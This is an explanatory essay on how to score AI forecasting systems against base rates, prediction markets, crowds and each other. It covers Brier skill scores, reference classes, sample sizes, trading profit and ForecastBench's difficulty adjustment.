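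A different problem with hindsight rates is that they fit the chance variation in a small sample. If each of n independent questions has a true chance q of resolving Yes, the hindsight rate has an expected score of q(1 − q)(1 − 1/n). A rate estimated from m earlier questions of the same kind has an expected score of q(1 − q)(1 + 1/m). With hundreds of questions the difference is tiny. With ten, the hindsight rate's expected score is 10% better than the true rate's, and with one, the hindsight rate is the answer itself. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) recommends using independent data where possible, and otherwise cross-validation, which here would mean estimating the rate for each question from the other questions.

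I think comparing a forecaster with a past rate shows whether it beat something people could have used at the time, while comparing it with a hindsight rate from a large sample shows whether it beat every constant forecast, including ones that nobody had reason to choose.

### Skill from knowing only the category

Suppose a question set has two equally large categories. In one, 10% of questions resolve Yes, and in the other, 90% do. A forecaster who knows only these rates answers 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, and gets a Brier score of 0.09. Forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% on every question scores 0.25, so the forecaster's skill against that baseline is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. The skill is 0 against a baseline that uses each category's own rate.

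Hamill and Juras showed that pooling forecasts from places with different climates can produce a high skill score even when the forecasts contain no information about a particular day. They imagined two islands where each day's maximum temperature was a random draw from the island's own distribution, and the forecasts were independent draws from the same distribution. The event to predict was a temperature above zero. When both islands had the same average temperature, the forecasts had no skill. As the averages moved apart, one above zero and one below, the pooled skill score rose steadily towards 1.

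They also found a large effect in real data, using the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts. For forecasts of more than 5 mm of winter rain in a day across the United States, pooling all locations gave a score of about 0.415, while grouping locations by how often such rain falls and averaging the groups' scores gave about 0.28.

Pooling also makes real differences between forecasters look smaller. In the example with two categories, a second forecaster who knows something about individual questions might score 0.06. The two forecasters' skill scores are then 0 and 0.33 against category rates, but 0.64 and 0.76 against the pooled rate.

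Whether category knowledge deserves credit depends on the purpose of the test. It is useful for an AI forecaster to learn on its own that governments rarely meet announced deadlines. But anyone with a spreadsheet of past questions could find the same pattern, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the model can judge individual events.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) compared five models with a pooled hindsight rate on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Of these questions, 40% resolved Yes, so the baseline scored 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat it, scoring 0.227, a reported skill of 0.057. Among categories with at least ten questions, the share of Yes varied from 21% for elections to 60% for questions about companies. A baseline that used each category's hindsight rate would have scored about 0.224, slightly better than Claude. But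 that comparison is unfair to Claude, because the baseline's 13 category rates were fitted to the outcomes, several of them on fewer than ten questions. The 1/n formula suggests that this fitting lowered the baseline's score by about 0.009. The true category rates would therefore have scored about 0.233, leaving Claude with a skill of about 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from luck on 300 questions.

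The other four models had skill scores between −0.41 and −0.80, which Nel describes as worse than uninformed guessing. I suspect part of this is a misunderstanding about the answer format. The prompt asked for a yes or no, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If its answers had matched those numbers, it would have said yes almost every time and been right on about 40% of questions, but it was right on 65%. It probably often answered no and then gave its confidence in no, which the scoring treated as a high probability of yes.

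### Combining categories

Even with a separate base rate for each category, there is more than one way to calculate an overall skill. Take two equally large categories again:

| | Open questions | Nearly settled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share resolving Yes | 50% | 2% |
| Baseline's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.0196 |
| Forecaster's Brier score | 0.15 | 0.0294 |
| Skill | +0.40 | −0.50 |

The same forecasts give this forecaster an overall skill of 0.53 against the pooled rate of 26%, 0.33 if we average the two baseline scores before taking the ratio, and −0.05 if we average the two skills.

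The 0.53 figure includes credit for knowing the category. Hamill and Juras propose the other two methods, which both remove that credit but weight the categories differently. Averaging the baseline scores first gives the open questions most of the influence, because their baseline score is much larger. Averaging the skills gives the two categories equal influence, so a loss of 0.01 on nearly settled questions outweighs a gain of 0.10 on open ones. For most purposes I prefer 0.33, along with the average edge of 0.045, because a loss of 0.01 then counts the same in either category.

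### Is the base rate too strong a baseline?

Meteorologists most often use an event's long-run frequency, which they call its climatology, as the baseline. Simon Mason criticised this choice in a 2004 paper on the Brier skill score, and *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) summarises and answers his argument. Mason was concerned that uninformed forecasters don't all get the same score. If the base rate is 10%, always forecasting 10% gives an expected skill of 0, but always forecasting 30% gives −0.44. Because the base rate is the best possible uninformed forecast, a forecaster with some real information can still have a skill near or below zero and look useless.

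The decomposition from the previous section shows when this happens. Against a hindsight base rate:

skill = (discrimination − calibration error) ÷ uncertainty term

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the two terms in the numerator as differences between scores. Discrimination is how much better the forecaster would score than the base-rate forecast after recalibration, which means replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed when the forecaster stated it. Calibration error is how much recalibration would improve the forecaster's score.

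Suppose the base rate is 10%, and a forecaster says 60% on a fifth of the questions and 5% on the rest. In the first group, 30% of questions resolve Yes, compared with 5% in the second. The forecaster has usefully identified questions that are six times as likely to resolve Yes as the rest. But its discrimination is 0.010 and its calibration error is 0.018, so its skill is −0.09. Changing every 60% forecast to 30% would raise the skill to +0.11.

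Mason proposed a baseline that depends on the forecasts under evaluation, so that uninformed forecasters would no longer expect negative scores. Jolliffe and Stephenson object that a positive score would then no longer imply skill. They also show that his goal conflicts with rewarding honesty. A score is equitable if every constant forecast has the same expected score. Now consider a forecaster who knows only the base rate. A strictly proper score must make reporting that rate better than reporting any other constant, while an equitable score must make them all equal. No score can do both. (Their own proof uses derivatives and covers a wide class of scores that average over questions.)

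They consider properness more important than equitability, and suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast, which for the Brier score is the base rate. They also correct Mason's claim that a skill score measured against a hindsight base rate is proper. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, came to accept their main point, saying that uninformed forecasts differ in calibration and so should get different scores, and that equitability isn't important for probability forecasts.

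Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, found that a score can still be both proper and equitable if it is allowed to jump instead of changing smoothly, though it is then not strictly proper. For example, with a base rate of 10%, a score could give a forecast above 10% a penalty of 0.1 if the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10% or below a penalty of 0.9 if it does, and zero otherwise. Any constant forecast then has an expected penalty of 0.09, and honest reporting is optimal. But forecasts of 11% and 99% always get the same score, so this would be a poor way to evaluate or train a forecaster whose exact probabilities matter.

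The base rate therefore seems a fair baseline, provided we interpret negative skill scores correctly. A negative score means that the stated probabilities did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, but the forecaster may still have information that recalibration would recover.

### When the ratio is unstable

*Do High Skill Scores Mean Good Forecasts?* (Mason, 2007) uses John Finley's tornado forecasts to show how dividing by a small number can mislead. Finley made 2,803 yes-or-no forecasts and was right 96.6% of the time. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, since there were only 51 tornadoes. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, but Finley made 95 errors to the baseline's 51, so his skill was −86%, even though he correctly predicted 28 of the tornadoes.

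Probability forecasts have the same problem when nearly every question resolves the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives one question a 50% chance and 99 others a 1% chance, and exactly one question resolves Yes. Forecasting the hindsight base rate of 1% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.0099. The forecaster's skill score is 0.74 if the 50% question resolves Yes, but −0.25 if one of the others does. The edge, which is the base rate's Brier score minus the forecaster's, changes from +0.007 to −0.002, which few people would consider a large difference.

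If no question resolves Yes, the hindsight baseline scores zero and the ratio is undefined. This would happen if an evaluator treated the 20 vaccine questions in Kevin Murphy's ForecastBench samples as a category. A forecaster who gave each vaccine a 1% chance would have a nearly perfect Brier score but no meaningful skill score.

Short samples also bias the ratio. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good forecasters who predict a number, with independent, normally distributed errors. The expected skill of one against the other over N forecasts is −2/(N − 2) rather than zero, which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for a hundred. This holds whichever forecaster is the baseline, so each looks worse than the other on average. The bias arises because the baseline's score is in the denominator, so samples where the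 baseline does well by chance lower the skill score more than samples where it does badly raise it. In simulations, Wheatcroft also found biases with the Brier and log scores, but none in the plain difference between the forecasters' scores.

He also points out that a skill of 1 is usually impossible, because even the best possible forecaster can't remove all uncertainty. In the two earlier question sets, both with 50% Yes answers, a forecaster who knows every true probability has an expected skill of 0 on the coin flips and 0.81 on the other set. A skill of 0.20 would be luck on the coin flips and a poor result on the other set. Dividing by the baseline's score corrects for the base rate but not for question difficulty.

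Wheatcroft concludes that the difference between a forecaster's score and the baseline's is usually a better measure than their ratio. I mostly agree, at least for small or lopsided question sets, although the largest achievable improvement over the baseline also depends on the questions.

### Base rates for one-off events

A category baseline needs a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to the event being forecast. The choice is fairly clear for rain in a particular town in January, but not for the question of whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. That class could be all Polymarket questions, all questions about diplomatic meetings, or all attempts at talks between these two governments.

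The choice of reference class can determine whether the forecaster seems to have done well. The model's forecast of 20% in the earlier example scored 0.04. If a broad class gives a base rate of 30%, the baseline scores 0.09 and the model has an edge of +0.05. If a narrower class gives 5%, the baseline scores 0.0025 and the edge is about −0.04.

A narrower reference class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 10% of the time and belongs to a broader class that happens 20% of the time. Forecasting the broad rate adds (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 to the baseline's average Brier score. Forecasting a narrow rate estimated from m past cases adds 0.09/m on average, so the narrow class is better once it has more than nine cases. For many political events, the narrow class has fewer. Hamill and Juras had 25 winters of rainfall data, so they could test this directly.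 They stopped at six groups of locations because using more made no appreciable difference.

Evaluators can also choose a class that gives the result they want. Mason's talk includes a satirical list of ways to oversell forecasts, and the first is to choose the skill score and baseline that make you look best and your competitor worst. Fixing the rule for choosing classes before the outcomes are known, and applying it to every question and forecaster, partly guards against this.

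No rule can supply a good reference class for an event with no close precedent. The evaluator has to use a broad one, and a forecaster can then beat the resulting base-rate forecast just by finding a better comparison. Most of the skill in forecasting such events may lie in choosing that comparison.

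## What does it take to beat a crowd or a market?

An evaluator who uses a market price as the baseline doesn't have to choose a reference class, because traders have already decided which past cases matter and how far recent news should move the odds. Since the price reflects those judgments, it is much harder to beat than a base rate.

On one question, let b be the market price when the forecaster answers, p the forecast and y the outcome. The forecaster's edge is:

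edge = (b − y)² − (p − y)²

Copying the price gives an edge of exactly zero. If the event has a true probability q, both expected scores contain the same q(1 − q), which cancels:

expected edge = (b − q)² − (p − q)²

A forecaster has an edge only if it is closer to the truth than the price is, so easy questions don't help by themselves. Its expected edge can never exceed (b − q)², the market's squared error. For an average edge of 0.02, even a perfect forecaster needs prices that are typically off by 14 percentage points. If prices are typically off by five points, the average edge can't exceed 0.0025. Edge still depends on the questions, because nobody can have an edge on coin flips that trade at 50 cents.

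### Discrimination and calibration

Over a whole set of questions, the forecaster and the market share the same uncertainty term, so it cancels when Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract one Murphy decomposition from the other:

edge = (forecaster's discrimination − market's discrimination) + (market's calibration error − forecaster's calibration error)

Suppose a market prices every question in a set at 60%. Half of the questions have a true chance of 70% and half have 50%, so the market is perfectly calibrated but its prices don't distinguish the two kinds. A forecaster can tell them apart but exaggerates the difference, giving 90% for the first kind and 30% for the second.

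| | Uncertainty term | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Forecaster | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The forecaster's forecasts contain some information that the market's don't, which gains it 0.01 in discrimination, but it loses 0.04 in calibration, so its edge over the market is −0.03.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect heavily traded markets to be close to calibrated already. If so, a forecaster can beat them only if its advantage in discrimination is larger than its own calibration error. They think realistic edges over such markets are around 0.01 to 0.03, but by the 14-point calculation above, even the middle of that range looks optimistic.

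### How many questions does it take?

Small edges are hard to tell from luck. Expanding the squares in the definition of edge, the y² terms cancel:

edge = b² − p² − 2y(b − p)

Only y is random here. It has variance q(1 − q), and multiplying a random quantity by 2(b − p) multiplies its variance by the square of that, so:

variance of edge on one question = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

For an event with a 50% chance and a forecast 0.15 away from the price, the variance is 0.0225 and the standard deviation is 0.15. A true edge of 0.02 is small by comparison. Moving the forecast further from the market price makes a real edge larger but also makes the result noisier.

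Averaging over n independent questions shrinks the standard deviation to 0.15/√n, which is the standard error. A one-sided test at the 5% level accepts an edge as real if the average is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, a forecaster needs a true edge another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in total. So:

n = (2.487 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 348

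Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who derived this for their benchmark Foresight Arena, give the numbers for other edges under the same assumptions:

| True edge | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.05 | 56 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed. Very likely or very unlikely events require fewer questions because their outcomes vary less. If each event has a 10% chance instead of 50%, the 348 questions fall to about 125, although a market has less room to be wrong about such events.

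The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Each Foresight Arena round is designed to use about seven of the most heavily traded and discussed Polymarket questions, and several of those could easily depend on the same news story. If the edges within a round had a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions required would rise by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, to about 560.

(The paper also contains a leaderboard with the names of real models on it. The forecasts behind it come from a random-number generator, so it is no evidence about those models. It does illustrate the sample-size problem, because three simulated forecasters finished 0.003 to 0.005 ahead of the market after about 350 questions and none of those leads was statistically significant.)

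### Forecasting without seeing the price

*Do Your Own Research*, the source of the puzzling 0.254 in the opening section, is a good test of how far a model can get with research alone. Afifi and colleagues kept only Polymarket questions that were priced between 0.10 and 0.90 and had at least $5,000 of trading, and they set the forecast date 7 to 90 days before each question resolved. They trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on 2,113 of these questions and tested it on 265 later ones.

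Every model in the test had up to ten turns, in which it could make three web searches, read pages and look up financial data. The search filters blocked prediction-market sites so that no model could find the market price.

| | All 265 questions | 104 questions priced 0.30–0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained Qwen3.5 | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

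Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.019 to 0.032 worse than the trained model on the full set. Afifi and colleagues describe this result as a small open model beating every frontier model they tested, at about 5% of the cost of Claude Opus 4.5.

The lead over Claude Opus is far too small to distinguish from chance. The variance formula works for any two forecasters, with the rival's forecast in place of the market price. If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 0.15, confirming a true difference of 0.002 would take about 35,000 questions. The leads over the other three models are more credible. The cost saving doesn't depend on whether these leads are real, and matching Claude Opus at a twentieth of the cost would be a useful result.

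But every model here scored worse than a constant 50%. Since the uncertainty term is at most 0.25, the trained model must have lost more through calibration error than it gained in discrimination from its research. Training reduced the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128, the lowest of any model in the test, but that wasn't enough to beat the constant forecast.

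Afifi and colleagues gave models a score of 0.25 whenever they declined to answer. This normally penalizes models, but it helped them in this test because their actual answers averaged worse than 0.25. The untrained Qwen model answered only 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94%, so both look slightly better than they should, and the benefit of training looks slightly smaller.

Against the market, the trained model's edge was −0.065. If the prices had been exactly right, its forecasts would typically have been off by 25 percentage points. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model's lead over its rivals was widest on the 104 most uncertain questions. It also trailed the market by the least there, with an edge of −0.042. On the other 161 questions, where the price leaned clearly towards Yes or No, the averages imply an edge of about −0.08. Most of the market's advantage over the models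 came from correctly pricing some events as fairly likely or fairly unlikely.

Afifi and colleagues also ran a version in which models could look up the price. Scores then ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, and no model reliably beat the market's 0.189. Without the price, the frontier models scored between 0.055 and 0.075 worse, and the Qwen models about 0.04 worse. These differences are many times larger than the gap between the trained model and Claude Opus, so an evaluator could reverse their ranking by giving only one of them the price.

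Their conclusion that a test with the price visible measures copying seems too strong, because a model that simply copied the price would have scored 0.189, and some did noticeably worse. Models can also ignore a price they have access to. The model that gave the 20% forecast for a meeting between Trump and Iran was taking this version of the test and never looked up the price. Testing with the price visible shows whether a forecaster can improve on the market, which is what a trader would want to know, while hiding the price shows how well it can forecast on its own.

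### Two more comparisons with Polymarket

On Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues asked 12 models about 230 Polymarket events, each at several dates, and gave them a searchable archive of news up to each date. Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so the scores are on the summed scale from 0 to 2. The market scored 0.498. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, an edge of −0.048, and the other 11 did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.650 with no research tools, so research and note-taking closed about two-thirds of its gap to the market.

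The market's lead over the models grew as events approached. Between the first and last thirds of an event's life, the market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438, while the average for models with research tools but no notes improved only from 0.670 to 0.606. Ye and colleagues note that traders may have information that isn't in the news archive. Unlike a model limited to archived articles, a trader can watch a live count or follow a specialist account. Part of the growing gap therefore comes from a difference in information rather than from the models' judgment.

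The smallest deficit comes from Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Their agent periodically writes a summary of its current probabilities, its evidence and what it still needs to find out, then discards everything else it has read and continues from the summary. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to work this way, using rewards from another language model that graded the quality of the research and reasoning without knowing the outcome.

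On 126 Polymarket questions from 31 August to 5 September 2026, the market's price at the submission deadline had a Brier score of 0.134:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Edge over the market |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues' best trained model | 0.147 | −0.012 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | −0.018 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.172 | −0.038 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 | −0.071 |
| The same base model before training | 0.221 | −0.087 |

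If the best model's forecasts typically differed from the price by 0.15, the standard error of its edge would be about 0.01, and its true edge could well be zero or −0.03. GPT-5.5's deficit is too large to be due to chance.

Overconfidence explains part of the difference between these models. GPT-5.5 gave one side a probability above 80% on about a third of the questions and was right on 79% of those. The market was that confident on 45% of the questions and was right on 95% of those. The best trained model gave one side a probability above 90% on 26 questions and was right on all of them.

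### Which price?

An evaluator has to decide when to read the price. In the earlier example, an event has a 50% chance today, and tomorrow's news will move that to either 20% or 80%. A perfect forecaster who answers today has an expected edge of −0.09 against tomorrow's price. A forecaster with no more skill than the market has an expected edge of +0.09 if it answers tomorrow and is scored against today's price.

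Both Foresight Arena and Chai and colleagues use the market price at the deadline for submitting forecasts, which works well if the forecaster answers just before the deadline. Forecast-Dojo uses a day's average price but lets models read every article dated that day. A model may therefore read evening news that came out after most of the day's trading, which gives it a small advantage over the market.

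A thinly traded market is easier to beat because its price can be out of date or moved by one person. A positive edge over such a market might only reflect the lack of trading. Forecast-Dojo requires regular trading, but for events with several outcomes, a day counts as active with five trades and 50 contracts. Each contract pays at most a dollar, so $50 of trading can be enough. *Do Your Own Research* sets a $5,000 minimum on a question's total volume, but the price could still be out of date on the forecast date.

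The most serious problems come from using outcomes to select questions. Ye and colleagues removed events whose market price was already very close to the eventual outcome, because such events leave little to forecast. Suppose a market prices 100 events at 0.98 and 98 of them happen, so it is perfectly calibrated. The filter removes those 98 and keeps the two that didn't happen. On those two, the market has a Brier score of 0.96, and a forecaster who always says 50% has an edge of 0.71.

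Another filter in Forecast-Dojo removes events whose price moved little overall, unless it drifted towards the eventual outcome. This keeps events where the price started too far from the outcome, which also makes the market look worse. The filter in *Do Your Own Research* uses only the price, so it doesn't have this problem. The market beat the models in Forecast-Dojo despite this bias, which makes their defeat more convincing, but a narrow win by a model on the same questions would be hard to trust.

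### Metaculus's peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus measures one forecaster's edge over another in log scores instead of Brier scores. On a question with a fixed list of answers, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(P₁ ÷ P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what happened. If the first gave it 40% and the second 50%, the first scores −22 and the second +22. Ye and colleagues use the same formula without the factor of 100. On Metaculus's scale, GPT-5.6 Sol's result against Polymarket would be −10.4.

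A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average of its head-to-head scores against everyone else who answered, so all participants' peer scores add up to zero. Like edge, the peer score removes the part of the score that everyone gets because of the question itself, but its baseline is whoever else took part. If three people all gave 80% to what happened, each has a peer score of 0. If a fourth joins who gave it 20%, the other three rise to +46 without changing their forecasts.

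Peer scores earned against different groups therefore aren't directly comparable. The Metaculus community's combined forecast averages 14.8 against the site's users. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots in the spring 2026 AI forecasting tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9. But those bots were mostly competing with other bots, so the similar scores don't show that the bots are as good as the community.

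The tournament belongs to a series called FutureEval, which also compares bots with ten professional forecasters whom Metaculus chose for their track records. In spring, the professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Choosing the team on separate questions matters because the best ten of 173 bots on any set will include some that were lucky on that set.

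Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the professionals for each season:

| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means the difference was about a quarter of one percent. The p-value for the summer result is 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in more than nine out of ten seasons.

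A p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −6.5 to +6 points, so the result doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be noise, but the change from spring to summer could easily be noise.

The result also depends on comparing teams. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The median of a large group of mediocre forecasters is easier to beat than the median of ten good ones, so the difficulty of beating "the crowd" depends on who is in it.

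### Why trading profit differs from edge

Letting an AI trade is a direct test of whether it can beat a market. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its starting capital. The same models started trading on Polymarket on 9 February and lost 1.1% on average there.

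Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is a demanding test, because a trader makes money only where the market is wrong. Repeatedly buying at 20 cents and being right shows far more skill than buying at 99 cents and being right. This is a good argument against judging traders by how often they win. One model won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket trades, but someone who only buys contracts at 90 cents should win about 90% of the time without knowing anything. The argument doesn't favor profit over edge, because edge also compares the forecaster with the price.

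Rearranging the definition of edge shows how the two are related:

edge = 2(p − b)(y − b) − (p − b)²

Someone who buys k contracts at price b makes a profit of k(y − b). The first term is therefore the profit from buying 2(p − b) contracts, or from betting on No if p is below b. The second term is a penalty for disagreeing with the market that grows with the square of the gap between p and b.

The profit from buying a single contract depends on being on the right side of the price, and hardly at all on whether the forecaster's probability is accurate. Suppose the price is 0.60, the true chance is 70% and the forecaster says 95%. Buying one contract has an expected profit of 10 cents, the same as if the forecaster had correctly said 70%. But the forecaster's expected edge is 0.10² − 0.25² ≈ −0.05, because the forecast is further from the true chance than the price is.

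Profit also depends on how much the trader bets. Suppose two contracts each cost 50 cents. The forecaster gives one event a 70% chance, which is correct, and the other a 55% chance, when its true chance is 45%. Its average edge is about +0.016. If it buys one contract on the first event and ten on the second, it will on average gain 20 cents on the first and lose 50 cents on the second. Zhang and colleagues capped each position at 15% of an account's value, which limits the damage from bad sizing but doesn't remove it.

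Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices reduce profit further. Evaluators usually calculate edge from the midpoint between the two prices, but a trader may not be able to buy at that price. Zhang and colleagues also valued open positions at what the models could sell them for immediately, so a new position showed a loss from the start.

The same six models did much worse on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but it's hard to say why, because the conditions differed. On Kalshi they chose from 29 preselected series of markets, while on Polymarket they could search the whole site. They also traded on Polymarket for only half as long. The results are evidence that these models were poor traders in early 2026, but they don't show how accurate the models' probabilities were.

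Large profits are ambiguous in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports a startup founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The blog's author believes him. Founders have an interest in telling such stories, and those whose systems lost money have less reason to talk. Even if the story is true, the AI might lose to the market on an assigned set of questions, because a trader can skip questions on which it has no advantage, while an average edge is calculated over every question. If systems like this trade on a large scale, market prices will increasingly reflect AI forecasts and become harder to beat.

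### Losing to the market and still improving it

A forecaster with a negative edge can still be useful to someone who already has the market price. The forecaster in the earlier example said 90% and 30% where the truth was 70% and 50%, and the market said 60% for everything. Here is what happens when we average its forecasts with the price:

| Weight on the forecaster | Resulting forecasts | Brier score | Edge |
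|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (market alone) | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.2300 | +0.0100 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.2325 | +0.0075 |
| 1 (forecaster alone) | 0.90 and 0.30 | 0.2700 | −0.0300 |

Averaging with the price shrinks the forecaster's exaggerated disagreements and keeps their direction, which was right.

The general rule follows from the rearranged definition of edge. Giving the forecaster a weight of w replaces p − b with w(p − b). Let A be the forecaster's own average edge and D the average of (p − b)², its squared disagreement with the price. Then:

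edge of the mixture = wA + w(1 − w)D

The second term is always positive for weights between 0 and 1, so disagreement itself adds to the edge. A small enough weight gives a positive edge whenever A is greater than −D. This condition holds exactly when the average of (p − b)(y − b) is positive, so betting in proportion to the forecaster's disagreements would make money before costs. The best weight is (A + D) ÷ 2D. In the example, A is −0.03 and D is 0.09, so the best weight is 1/3.

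Readers could check this if evaluators published D along with the edge. Mixing the market price with forecasts from Chai and colleagues' best model, which has an edge of −0.012, would improve on the market if those forecasts typically differed from the price by more than 11 percentage points. The trained model in *Do Your Own Research*, with an edge of −0.065, would need to differ by more than 25 points. Anyone using such a mixture should choose the weight using earlier questions, because the weight that works best in hindsight always gives an edge of at least zero, even when the forecasts contain no information.

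## How can forecasters who answered different questions be compared?

A weaker forecaster can easily get the better raw score by answering easier questions. Here two forecasters each answer 100 questions from a pool that is half easy and half hard:

| | Questions answered | Brier score on easy | Brier score on hard | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
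| Forecaster B | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.168 |

B is better on both kinds of question, but A's raw score is much better.

To correct this by hand, we need a reference forecaster that answered every question. If the market scored 0.05 on the easy questions and 0.22 on the hard ones, it would average 0.084 on A's questions and 0.186 on B's. A therefore did 0.012 worse than the market, and B did 0.018 better. Adding the market's average over the whole pool, 0.135, to these differences gives adjusted scores of 0.147 for A and 0.117 for B.

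The correction matters because scores usually vary far more between questions than between forecasters. Across the seven models compared in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), the question accounts for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, and models join and leave, so many pairs of forecasters have few questions in common. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give this as the reason the benchmark stopped ranking by raw Brier scores in October 2025. For each question, the difficulty-adjusted score is:

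adjusted score = b − γ + γ̄

Here b is the forecaster's Brier score, γ is the question's estimated difficulty and γ̄ is the average difficulty of the pool. A forecaster's result is the average over the questions it answered.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, γ is the market's Brier score on that question, so the adjusted score is γ̄ minus the forecaster's edge. This measure of difficulty also includes the luck that all forecasters share, so subtracting γ removes most of that luck. For example, if a market prices an event at 10% and it happens, γ is 0.81, however simple the question was.

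The market is scored on its price from the day forecasts are due, but forecasters see a price from about ten days earlier. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores from public data and found that the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 on 3,175 questions, compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one. A forecaster that copies the price in its prompt therefore scores slightly worse than the market.

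Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores, using a two-way fixed-effects model:

b_ij = α_i + γ_j + ε_ij

The score of forecaster i on question j is the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect γ_j and a residual. The forecaster effects sum to zero, so γ_j is the score an average forecaster would get on question j.

In this small example, the early forecaster and the late model have no questions in common, but a third forecaster answered everything:

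| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.150 |
| Bridging model | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.135 |
| Late model | – | – | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.060 |

The early forecaster beats the bridging model by 0.04 on each question they share, and the late model beats it by 0.02. If the bridging model's effect is a, the other two are a − 0.04 and a − 0.02. The three effects add up to zero, so a is 0.02, and the effects are −0.02 for the early forecaster, +0.02 for the bridging model and 0 for the late model. Subtracting these from the scores gives question difficulties of 0.12, 0.22, 0.02 and 0.10, which average 0.115. Adding each effect to that average gives adjusted scores of 0.095 for the early forecaster, 0.135 for the bridging model and 0.115 for the late model, so the early forecaster moves from the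 worst raw average to first place.

Real scores never fit this model exactly, so the effects are chosen to minimize the sum of squared differences between the actual and predicted scores. Kevin Murphy describes a simple method that sets each question's difficulty to the average of its scores after subtracting the forecaster effects, then sets each forecaster's effect to the average of its scores after subtracting the question difficulties. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

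A common shortcut, used in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), is to subtract each question's mean score without adjusting for how good the other forecasters on that question were. In the example, this would give the early forecaster −0.02 and the late model −0.01, which halves the gap between them.

A two-way ranking is the same whether it uses edge or the Brier score. As *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) points out, the market's score on a question is the same for every forecaster, so the question effect absorbs it.

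### Where the two-way model can fail

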